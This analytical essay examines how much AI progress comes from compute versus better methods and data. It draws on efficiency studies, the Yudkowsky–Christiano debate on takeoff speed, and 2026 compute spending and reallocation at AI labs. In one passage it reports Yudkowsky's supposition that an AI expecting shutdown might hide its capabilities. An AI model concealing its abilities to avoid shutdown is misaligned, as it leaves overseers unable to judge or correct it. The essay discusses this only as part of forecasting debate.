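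The October average also obscures the work that took the most compute. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean it needed much more than three hours. On 20 November djbinder records a bigger result, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, using internal Claude models at Anthropic, where he works.

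If a company publishes an AI-generated proof without a token count, readers can't tell whether a better model or more inference compute made the difference. Researchers could find out by giving an older model the same number of tokens and agents, or by running the new model with far fewer. Testing an older model is cleaner, because a model trained after publication may have had the proof in its training data.

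## How much progress is left after compute is removed, and can the two be separated?

For a single program such as AlphaGo, the residual is the strength that extra compute does not explain. For a whole field, researchers usually express it as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Most estimates for language models lie between 3 and 20, but their error ranges run from no progress to several hundredfold a year. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured saving appeared only because developers kept enlarging their training runs. Because such a gain needs both the compute and the method, any division of it between the two is a convention.

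### Following a fixed score

One way to estimate the rate of software progress is to choose a level of performance and select each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. Plotting the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates gives a falling line whose slope is the rate. If the least compute used to reach that level was 10^24 FLOP one year and 10^23 FLOP the next, the rate is tenfold a year.

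The 44-fold saving over AlexNet is the cleanest example of this method, because Hernandez and Brown trained most of the networks themselves. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among the top five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the images needed to reach that target. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which gives the 44-fold saving. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, needed 11 times fewer passes but 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so its saving was only 4.3-fold.

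A 44-fold saving over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Even in this controlled comparison, small choices changed the measured saving. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Many later networks reached the target accuracy exactly when their training schedule suddenly cut the size of each adjustment to the network's weights. Hernandez and Brown made the cut gradual, which often increased the measured saving two- to fourfold without a meaningful effect on final accuracy.

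Retraining large language models would cost far too much, so researchers rely on published scores and outside estimates of compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used both for models from 2023 to 2025, taking scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, a line tracks how the compute needed to reach it fell over time. The median slope was 16-fold a year, while an average using Scher's own weights was about 60-fold. The results vary partly because each line rests on a handful of models. One line implies a 30,000-fold saving per year, which Epoch AI calls ludicrous. Scher's overall judgement for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

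Scher calls this catch-up progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier. A developer trying to match last year's best model knows it can be done and may be able to train on that model's answers. A company trying to set a new record has neither advantage, so its software may improve more slowly than the catch-up rate.

### Fitting one equation to many models

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the systems at once. The simplest version adds the date to the straight-line model:

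S = k·log10(F) + g·t + c

Here t is the release date in years, g is the yearly gain in score at a fixed amount of compute, and c is a constant. The compute needed for a given score then falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) each year.

The effects of compute and other progress are hard to separate because training compute rises over time. Suppose it grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step, and the best scores rise by 0.55 units a year, as they do on the scale behind the ECI. If k is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute and g is the yearly gain at fixed compute, then 0.7k + g = 0.55, which many pairs of values satisfy. If k is 0.5, g is 0.2 and the compute needed for a given score falls 2.5-fold a year. If k is 0.3, g is 0.34 and it falls almost 14-fold. Finding out which pair is right requires models trained with unusually much or little compute for their date.

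Ho and colleagues therefore estimate k separately, from three generations of Meta's Llama models with four sizes in each. They subtract compute's predicted contribution from every model's score and measure how fast the remainder rises among the leading models. With the average k of 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute, the remainder rises by 0.30 units a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 10^(0.30/0.39), or about six, each year.

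That result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate the slope. The first Llama models gained 0.41 units from ten times the compute, which implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold per year. Llama 2 gained 0.46, which implies fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gained only 0.28, which implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to exclude it. A shortage of training text for the larger Llama 3.1 models may have lowered the slope, which would make software progress look too fast.

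An earlier paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), uses model size and the amount of training data in place of compute. It covers hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The next table compares its result with the others, using the ranges that Epoch AI and the original researchers give.

| Systems covered | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
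|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (the 2024 paper) | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Language models with ECI-type scores | Slopes from Llama models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Language models with ECI-type scores | Ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Language models with ECI-type scores | Fixed score | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
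| Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200, around an overall judgement of 20 |

Three of the rows come from one paper and use much the same data, yet their central estimates differ more than threefold. The choice of method therefore affects the estimate about as much as the choice of models does.

### Biases in the estimates

Both methods need each model's training compute, release date and score on a scale that stays useful for years. Companies often withhold compute figures, and many benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few models have all three.

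Statistical models usually also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at a given date. If the richest laboratories also have the best methods, a regression attributes some of the benefit of those methods to compute and understates software progress. If laboratories with fewer chips work harder on efficiency, it overstates software progress. Parker Whitfill, who has studied this bias, argues that it could be large in either direction. According to Epoch AI, software progress could have been up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper estimated.

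Distillation makes progress look faster because the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. Its savings also don't translate into effective compute in the usual way. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce most of its abilities with much less compute, but that doesn't mean the same technique would produce a far better model with 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude the distilled models they can identify from their main estimate.

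Developers also choose training data that resemble the benchmarks. A new model can then match an older one's test score with much less compute but be less useful elsewhere. Anson Ho thinks this should make us slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, but not much, because models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks. Most of the estimates also largely leave out post-training, which follows the main training run.

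In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that the compute requirement falls about tenfold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He admits that this guess might change from day to day. He puts more trust in the broader conclusion that the requirement falls several-fold a year, because quite different approaches agree on it. One of them, a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, gives two- to fivefold a year.

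The range matters for judging breakthroughs because the assumed rate of software progress determines how many years of progress a residual represents. DeepSeek-V3's 12-fold compute saving over Llama 3.1 405B equals 3.6 years of progress at twofold a year, 13 months at tenfold and less than eight months at fiftyfold. Forecasters who agree on the facts about the model could therefore call it a notable jump or an ordinary one, depending on the rate they assume.

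### Where the savings came from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If software improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a million-fold in that time. But the two models have fairly similar designs, and Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between them account for so large a gain.

Gundlach and colleagues undid known improvements to try to account for the 22,000-fold reduction in compute that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

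Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, which sets how strongly each unit in the network responds, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05. The largest gain from the network's design, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps signals at a steady size to an earlier point in each layer.

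Even these figures exaggerate the total, because the gains do not multiply. Multiplying the gains from four of the changes gives a factor of 3.4, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.3. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the parts around it, so a tester would overrate the modern engine.

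Changing the whole design from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a larger gain, 6.3-fold at a loss of 5.3. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and was a standard design for language models before the Transformer arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: twofold for mixture of experts, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That brought the total to about 60-fold, and 22,000 is more than 350 times larger.

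They found most of the missing factor by training LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to 11 million and 29 million parameters respectively. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised version of the paper puts these figures at 7.9 and 29. A Transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the later changes to its components helped about as much at every size they tested.

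The move from LSTMs to Transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues identify one more, the rebalancing of model size and training text that led to DeepMind's Chinchilla. They derived its effect mathematically rather than from new training runs. Rebalancing makes little difference at around 10^20 FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed about tenfold in the largest runs they consider.

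They then extended the fitted lines to the compute of later models.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed frontier training compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Gain from LSTM to early Transformer | 725 | 846 |
| Gain from rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | about 10 |
| Gain from all other improvements | 2.6 | about 2.5 |
| Total gain over an LSTM | 6,930 | 21,400 |

The assumed frontier follows a trend line through notable models and lies well below the largest runs. GPT-3, for example, had already used more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. A total gain of 6,930-fold over the 11 years to 2023 averages 2.2-fold a year and is only about three times smaller than the earlier estimate. The revised version of the paper lowers the total for 2023 to 3,360-fold, with a range from 485 to 35,860 in one test of its assumptions.

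The larger totals apply only to developers who kept increasing training compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if training compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Gundlach and colleagues mention a smaller gain of about 20-fold at that scale. Even using the 155-fold figure, about half of the 21,400-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, appeared only because training runs grew.

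Measured progress can therefore continue even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Its software appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the yearly improvement is zero if mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain.

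### Dividing the credit

Suppose a laboratory trains an LSTM with 10^15 FLOP, then replaces it with a Transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, 30 times as much compute. To match this Transformer, an LSTM would need 26 times the Transformer's compute. Measured relative to the original LSTM, effective compute has therefore risen 30 × 26 = 780-fold. How much of that rise should we credit to the Transformer?

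| Order of the changes | Gain from the new method | Gain from more compute | Method's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first, then compute | 6.3-fold | 124-fold | 28% |
| Compute first, then method | 26-fold | 30-fold | 49% |

Both rows start and end with the same two systems, and the gains in each row multiply to 780. The shares still differ under the revised measurements, at 31% and 50%, so the disagreement is not specific to the earlier ones. No further experiment on these systems could show which share is correct, because the calculation already uses the performance of all four combinations of method and compute.

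More compute with the old method accounts for 51% of the logarithmic gain, and the new method with the old amount of compute accounts for 28%. The remaining 21%, a factor of about four, appears only when the laboratory makes both changes. We could split that part evenly and credit the Transformer with 38%, but this would be an accounting rule rather than a finding about the Transformer. If the two designs had improved with compute at the same rate, there would be no remainder to split, and the order in which we counted the changes would not affect the result.

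Specific questions do have definite answers. The LSTM would have fallen far short of the Transformer even with the new budget, because it would still have needed 26 times as much compute to match it. Someone deciding whether to adopt the Transformer on a small computer cares about the 6.3-fold gain. The laboratory would have lost 49% of the total gain without the Transformer and 72% without the extra compute. These figures add up to more than 100% because each includes the part of the gain that required both changes.

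Larger training runs also make algorithmic improvements easier to find. Forethought argues that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. On small machines, they might have attributed the difference to careful tuning. Some of the credit for finding the Transformer might therefore belong to compute, and past rates of software progress may be a poor guide to what AI researchers, human or artificial, could achieve without more compute.

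### How far the experiments can stretch

The largest totals depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTMs used less than 10^17, but their estimate for 2025 extends to 10^23. The difference between the two designs might grow more slowly, or stop growing, between the scales they tested and 10^23.

The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They cite a similar case involving optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters. Researchers long thought that an older optimizer was inherently worse for Transformers than a newer one called Adam, but later work closed much of the gap with better settings.

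The fitted lines, extended to the compute levels of 2017, imply that the Transformer, introduced that year, had a 91-fold advantage over the LSTM. The 2024 paper estimated 60-fold, and another group estimated 20- to 50-fold for runs of about 10^19 FLOP. All the estimates show a large gain, but they already differ by a factor of up to four or five, and the lines must be extended much further to reach modern models.

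Some omissions have the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant gain of at most twofold, but Forethought cites two later studies in which its advantage over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but either would increase the share of progress that depends on scale.

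The experiments also leave out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought thinks this training probably also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward its successes. Small models seldom solve them, and their performance levels off sooner. Nobody has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

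These objections make the 21,400-fold total doubtful, but they affect the problem of dividing credit much less, because that problem arises whenever two methods improve with compute at even slightly different rates.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better training data account for a large share of software progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth, and who would do much better than an unprepared child of equal ability, at least on that exam.

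The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers could hardly have detected this, because they measured how well models predict ordinary web text, and exercises that help a model pass a mathematics exam may not improve those predictions. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to Millidge's post, said the paper does not claim that the threefold gap between the 6,930-fold and 22,000-fold totals measures the contribution of better data, which is how some readers had interpreted it. The co-author added that nobody yet understands well how loss relates to performance on practical tasks.

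Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined seven published training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. A recipe covers everything except the data, such as the network's design and the learning schedule. The resulting models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

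At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44. So data seem to have mattered more than recipes at this scale, but their gains overlap, much like those of the Transformer's components.

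The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from a much bigger and messier collection. Strict selection also shrinks the supply, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. The value of filtering would then shrink with scale, while the Transformer's grows. The experiment also doesn't capture the benefit of recipes that prevent the breakdowns that can ruin very large training runs, because runs of 10^19 FLOP are too small to need much of that help.

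Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from published results. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to its scaling, add up to less than tenfold. That is at most about 30–40% a year. Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert on the topic, but he tests his account on a real case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the factor might break down:

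| Source of the saving | Byrnes's rough guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |

Cheaper hardware and better use of the chips lower the cost without reducing the number of operations. If the guesses are right, the saving in operations was about 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the rate for image recognition and far below the tenfold that Ho thinks likely for language models in general. But the comparison covers a small, old model, so it leaves out gains that appear only at larger scale and most of what companies have learned about post-training.

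Gains from using chips more efficiently can be counted twice. Byrnes imagines a company that achieves 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They might fairly call this a 1.5-fold gain from better software. But an analyst who estimates the company's compute from its number of chips and a steady 60% has already counted that gain as extra compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting inflates Dario Amodei's estimate of fourfold progress a year.

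## Does a jump matter less for takeoff if compute paid for it?

Even if researchers knew exactly how much of a jump came from compute, how much that part matters for takeoff would depend on what they want to forecast. It counts fully toward how suddenly a new ability will appear, because the ability appears no matter how much was spent on it. It counts for less in predicting whether such jumps will keep happening, because a field can go from a tiny budget to a huge one only once. Much of the argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over Go stems from this difference.

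### Which record answers which question

People who ask how fast takeoff will be may want to know quite different things.

| Question | Most useful record | Does it matter that compute paid for a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| How abruptly will new abilities reach the world? | Raw performance by date | No |
| How much warning will there be? | Spending, chip orders and data centres under construction | Yes, if outsiders can see the compute coming |
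| Can one project leap ahead of the rest? | Who has, or could buy, as much compute | Yes, because rivals with equal compute may be able to copy the result |

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a debate summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why the speed of takeoff matters. If takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming and can test systems slightly below human level, but many companies and governments will shape the outcome and none will control it. If it is sudden, safety methods have to be ready in advance, and the first team to succeed controls what happens next.

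Advance warning of a jump doesn't necessarily keep one company from controlling the result, though. A company might train a far stronger model in a data centre that it had spent two years building in public view. The raw performance record would jump, but nobody following the construction would be very surprised. Rivals without such a data centre still couldn't copy the result.

Even raw performance is only a rough guide to effects on the world, so Christiano states his view in economic terms. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky thinks economic output might not reflect the change at all. Regulators may keep useful systems out of the economy for years, and an AI system that expected people to shut it down might hide what it could do. Growth would then look ordinary until very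 late, even if AI abilities had improved smoothly.

### The argument over Go

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as proof that AI progress does not always follow a smooth exponential curve and that a new algorithm can produce a sudden gain, even without AI improving itself.

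AlphaGo Zero strengthened Yudkowsky's view. He had been arguing since 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance gradually as many companies contributed specialised parts. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design that ignored centuries of human Go knowledge. In two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond any human. This looked like "foom", his word for an extremely fast takeoff driven by self-improvement, even though no self-improvement was involved.

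Christiano, now the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, answered him in an online discussion in September 2021. Christiano thought AlphaGo's jump was small if measured from the programs of 2012. The version that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger than those programs. At the usual rate of one stone a year, AlphaGo was at most a year ahead of schedule, and he attributed one of the stones to extra compute during play.

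Christiano found AlphaGo Zero harder to fit to the trend. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used in play and something for the way self-play exaggerates rating differences. His estimate started at five years ahead and ended at about ten. His correction leaves out training compute, which had risen roughly a thousandfold since the first AlphaGo.

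By the end they roughly agreed on the size of the larger jump, but not on what it meant for AI in general. Christiano argued that Go had attracted extremely little investment, so a well-funded team was bound to make rapid progress. He expected companies to spend enormous sums on any AI technology that matters for takeoff, so a newcomer would have to beat an industry that had already tried most of the easy improvements. He also argued that if a system that could take over the world were worth a given sum, it would have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier on a system that could only transform the world.

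### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky doubts that steady investment produces steady results. He points out that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI technology as a whole, yet it broke the trend in Go. He also thinks a smooth rise in ability can have abrupt effects. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. An AI system that is slightly better at improving AI might cross a similar threshold.

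He has little faith in investors' foresight either. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, but they still reacted late to Covid and to trouble in the American mortgage market. The weaker system that Christiano expects to appear six months earlier may well exist, but it may lack the exciting result that would persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up.

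They also disagreed about compute-adjusted records. Christiano proposed measuring progress by how fast the compute needed for a given task falls, or by how much results improve with fixed resources. Yudkowsky replied that the first measure would be "a cool thing to measure" but was not obviously relevant to anything important. He wondered what it would show for Go in the AlphaGo years. Christiano guessed that nothing would look out of place. He seems to have been about right for the first AlphaGo, since the part of its jump not explained by compute equals roughly two to six years of software progress.

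Yudkowsky also worried that people could always find a measure that made a surprise look predictable afterwards. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That settles the complaint about the baseline, but he made the corrections years after the event. Anyone who adjusts a record in hindsight has to choose a slope, a starting date and a kind of compute, and can easily favour choices that give the expected answer. Publishing the method and a forecast in advance would be a good protection against this.

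### Does neglect explain the jump?

The claim of "at least a decade" is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case. He attributed it to DeepMind's researchers, but their paper said only that people had believed the feat was at least a decade away. That described expectations, such as Rémi Coulom's, rather than the trend in playing strength. The first AlphaGo was at most about five years ahead of the long-run trend. A decade fits AlphaGo Zero much better, as Christiano conceded.

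Christiano's claim about investment holds up well, since DeepMind had a much larger team and far more hardware than most of AlphaGo's rivals. Chess is a useful comparison because DeepMind used nearly the same method there. Many more people had worked on chess programs, and AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was worth only one or two years of progress. The lead may have been smaller partly because chess programs were already closer to perfect play. Deep Blue's eight-year jump is also consistent with the claim, since IBM built its own chips when rival programs ran on PCs.

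But neglect only explains why a large effort could help. It doesn't explain why this one helped so much. Coulom doubted that even a million times more computing power would let Crazy Stone beat professionals. Money let DeepMind hire people and train networks, but someone also had to find an effective way to evaluate positions.

It is harder to say whether heavy funding prevents jumps. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which did far better than specialists expected on a problem that many laboratories had worked on for decades. The mathematical results of 2026 are a stronger counterexample because they came from some of the best-funded companies in the world after decades of much slower progress.

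One could reply that this field was neglected too, because AI companies had spent very little on open problems before 2026, but we could call almost any field neglected after it jumps. To test Christiano's argument fairly, we would need to rank fields by past spending before the jumps happen, then see whether the neglected ones jump more often. His argument may also apply better to the AI industry's average progress than to any one use of its models. Companies can apply a general model to hundreds of small fields at once, and we can learn little from the industry's total budget about how much anyone had spent on each.

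### Why leave compute in

The simplest reason not to adjust for compute is that people have to deal with the system that exists, and a model's score at last year's level of compute describes a system that nobody is using. Fan Hui lost at Go to AlphaGo running on a cluster, and it didn't help him that the program was weaker on a laptop. If a company's model can break into a bank's computers, the bank needs to know when that became possible, even if more compute is what made it possible.

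A more technical reason is that companies often buy compute because a new method makes it worth buying:

better method → more performance from extra compute → larger budget → stronger system

Statisticians call compute a mediator here because part of the method's effect on performance passes through it. Adjusting for compute removes that part of the effect.

Suppose a company has a system that scores 1,000 points and cost $10 million to train. With its current method, ten times the compute would add only 50 points, so the company doesn't spend more. Then a researcher finds a method that scores 1,100 for the same money and gains 200 points from each tenfold increase in compute. The company spends $1 billion and reaches 1,500.

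| What we assume about the budget | Score without the new method | Gain due to the method |
|---|---|---|
| The company could not have spent more than $10 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| It would have spent $1 billion anyway | 1,100 | 400 |
| It spent $1 billion because of the new method | 1,000 | 500 |

Adjusting the new system's score to the old budget gives 100 points, as in the top row. That is right for a company that cannot raise money, but in the bottom row it leaves out four-fifths of the discovery's effect. We could not tell which row applies by measuring both methods at every level of compute, because the rows differ in what the company would have spent.

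Something like the bottom row probably happened with AlphaGo Zero. It learned from its own games, so it could keep using more compute, which gave DeepMind a reason to use a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky's remark about the company board describes the same sequence, in which an exciting result leads to more money.

Better AI can also lead to more compute through customers. In some of the models that Cunningham and colleagues describe, it raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It could hardly have raised so much money if its models had not improved. But investors' hopes and competition with OpenAI also pushed spending up, so we can't attribute the whole increase to better methods.

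### Why take compute out

The main reason to adjust for compute is to judge whether a past jump is likely to happen again. With AlphaGo, DeepMind could replace one programmer and a few machines with a large team and a cluster because nobody had done so before. Once the best-funded project in a field is large, the next one can't gain as much by adding people and machines. A forecaster who treated AlphaGo as typical of AI progress, without considering its budget, would expect too many similar jumps.

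Adjustment also helps because compute is easier to forecast than discoveries. Companies publish accounts, order chips and build data centres that take years to finish. Christiano's forecast of spending looks good so far. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected more like trillions before takeoff. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies alone will invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, though this covers much more than research, including data centre leases and power contracts.

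If forecasters can project compute and know how much progress it produces, they can predict the compute-driven part of future progress fairly well, and the remainder shows how much depends on new methods. The two parts are not independent, for the reasons in the invented example. If a new method suddenly makes much larger budgets worthwhile, a forecaster who treats spending as a separate trend will fail to predict the rise in spending.

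### Could spending rise another hundredfold?

Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026 is about $40 billion, some 90 times what it spent in 2023. So even a company that was already one of the leaders can increase its spending roughly a hundredfold. But the increase took about three years, and outsiders could follow it.

Another hundredfold increase would be far harder. It would take Anthropic's spending to $4 trillion a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so a hundred times as much would be $5 trillion. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and thinks a further acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Cheaper chips would help, but if compute per dollar grows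 1.5-fold a year, it rises only about 3.4-fold in three years.

A company could also take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over every AI chip on Earth would have increased its compute only seven- to tenfold. The five leading developers together probably used less than half, so as a group they could have slightly more than doubled their compute.

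A sudden hundredfold increase in training compute would also be less dramatic than it sounds. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, it would produce about 17 months of ordinary progress at once, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. This estimate is an average over many tests, so some abilities could still appear quite suddenly. The jump would also be larger with a new method that gained more from added compute.

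### Who could afford the same?

If a company gets ahead only by spending more, others with as much money should be able to catch up. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, though DeepMind's total could have been equivalent to anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. With several companies so close, none could count on keeping a lead it had gained only by spending more.

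Yet the ranking by compute is a poor guide to who has the best model. Epoch AI reports that in November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This may be partly because Anthropic's spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, but better methods probably also helped.

A rival may also fail to copy a result even when it has more than enough compute to do so. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 post, Daniel Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. Training GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as Google had used for AlphaGo Zero nearly three years earlier, so Google certainly had enough to train such a model. It lacked either the expertise or the belief that doing so was worthwhile.

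Yudkowsky suggested that DeepMind's lead in Go might have come from Google's special chips, the laboratory's expertise, or both. The explanation matters for takeoff because it affects how long a lead lasts. Competitors can match a lead based on chips once they can buy or build similar ones, but matching expertise depends on the knowledge spreading. Knowledge of DeepMind's method spread quickly, and Facebook released its own open-source version in 2018. Companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, so a lead based on expertise may last longer now.

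### Sudden shifts inside a company

A company can multiply its spending on one activity by a hundred more easily than it can multiply its total budget by that much. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models that write and test code for its own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. Token use by AI agents at the company grew about 22-fold over the same period.

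Since no share can exceed 100%, coding inference must have started at 1% of research compute or less. Its share can't grow another hundredfold unless it is still below 1%. Like Go before DeepMind, it was a neglected use of compute that could grow very quickly because it started from almost nothing. The difference is that a large company can always find new uses for its compute, so jumps like this can recur even when the total budget grows steadily.

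Median use of OpenAI's coding agent in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and that the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour.

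Monthly doubling cannot last long at that level. At $600 a day each, a thousand researchers would use about $220 million of inference a year. Eight more months of doubling would bring that to $56 billion a year, more than OpenAI's total compute commitment for 2026. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the difference would allow only a few more months of doubling.

Companies can also move compute quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra had used about a quarter of those chips and that roughly an eighth of the total moved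 to other models within a week. OpenAI moved compute away from its strongest model under its safety rules, but a company could move it the other way just as fast.

Such shifts undermine the argument that compute gives warning. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from chip sales and the electricity its data centres draw, but they can't see how the chips are used. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is so wide partly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI products. We know about the shifts at OpenAI only because the company chose to publish them.

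How much shifting compute could raise a model's abilities depends on where the compute goes. If final training runs still take about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, as they did in 2024, putting everything into one run would increase its compute about tenfold, equivalent to eight to nine months of ordinary progress by Ho and colleagues' figures. It would also stop all the experiments that produce the next methods. Moving compute to coding agents would raise abilities less directly, by helping researchers do more. OpenAI cautions that figures on agent use do not measure research progress, and that compute may limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

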